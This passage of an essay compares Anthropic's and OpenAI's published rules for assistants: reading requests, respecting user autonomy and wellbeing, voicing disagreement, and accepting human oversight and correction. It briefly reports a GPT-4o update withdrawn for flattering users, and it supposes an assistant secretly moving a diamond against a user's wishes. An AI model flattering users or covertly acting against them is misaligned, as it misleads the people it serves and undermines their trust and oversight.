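Anthropic wants Claude to consider several things when it helps someone. Claude should interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. If someone asks it to improve the flow of an essay, for example, it should leave the content alone. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request. Someone who asks it to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. Anthropic also lists unstated standards, such as keeping to the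 same programming language, and the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing.

Anthropic gives an example, close to Mill's rule about warnings, of what Claude should do when it thinks it knows better. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. The user's authority covers decisions "within their own life and purview", which would include the mountaineer's decision to climb but not obviously a plan that endangers other people.

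Anthropic comes close to an informed-preference theory of wellbeing. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. But Anthropic also says that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It wants Claude to care for users without being paternalistic, and admits that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give them when their wellbeing and autonomy conflict.

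The rule about human oversight is firmer. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody has noticed. This resembles the bias towards accepting correction that Demski suggested. Claude may still express disagreement and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, since refusing to help is a much smaller step than carrying out a plan against people's wishes.

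OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, starts from the user's freedom to direct the assistant, which it presents as a tool that should empower people and give them as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. Some rules are fixed, but users and developers can override many of the defaults. The company treats misunderstanding a task as a risk in itself, and gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses their files. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with more authority. If an instruction leaves details open, the model should fill them in while controlling side effects in the real world.

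OpenAI's treatment of disagreement resembles Anthropic's. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions, give critical feedback when appropriate, and not steer people with an agenda. An assistant that followed either company's rules would probably tell Fred that the diamond is in box B rather than secretly move it. The clearest difference is that Anthropic makes a user's long-term flourishing part of what it means to help them, while OpenAI puts more weight on who has the authority to give an instruction. That could matter for a user who never asks about their long-term interests and wouldn't welcome the subject.

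Both companies' rules draw on each of Demski's two aims, and neither company uses a formula for expected utility. Inferring the goal behind a request lets the assistant use knowledge that the user lacks. Deferring to the user after voicing a concern gives priority to the user's judgement, even when the assistant's is better, which resembles what most of Bartling's spectators did. The rules are much closer to Zhi-Xuan's standards for a role than to a utility function, but the companies decide the final wording themselves, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted all the stakeholders to agree on it.

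These documents state the companies' aims, and a model's behaviour can differ from them, as Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to its constitution. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. The gap can be wide, as it was in April 2025, when OpenAI had already published its commitment to critical feedback but released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for flattering users.
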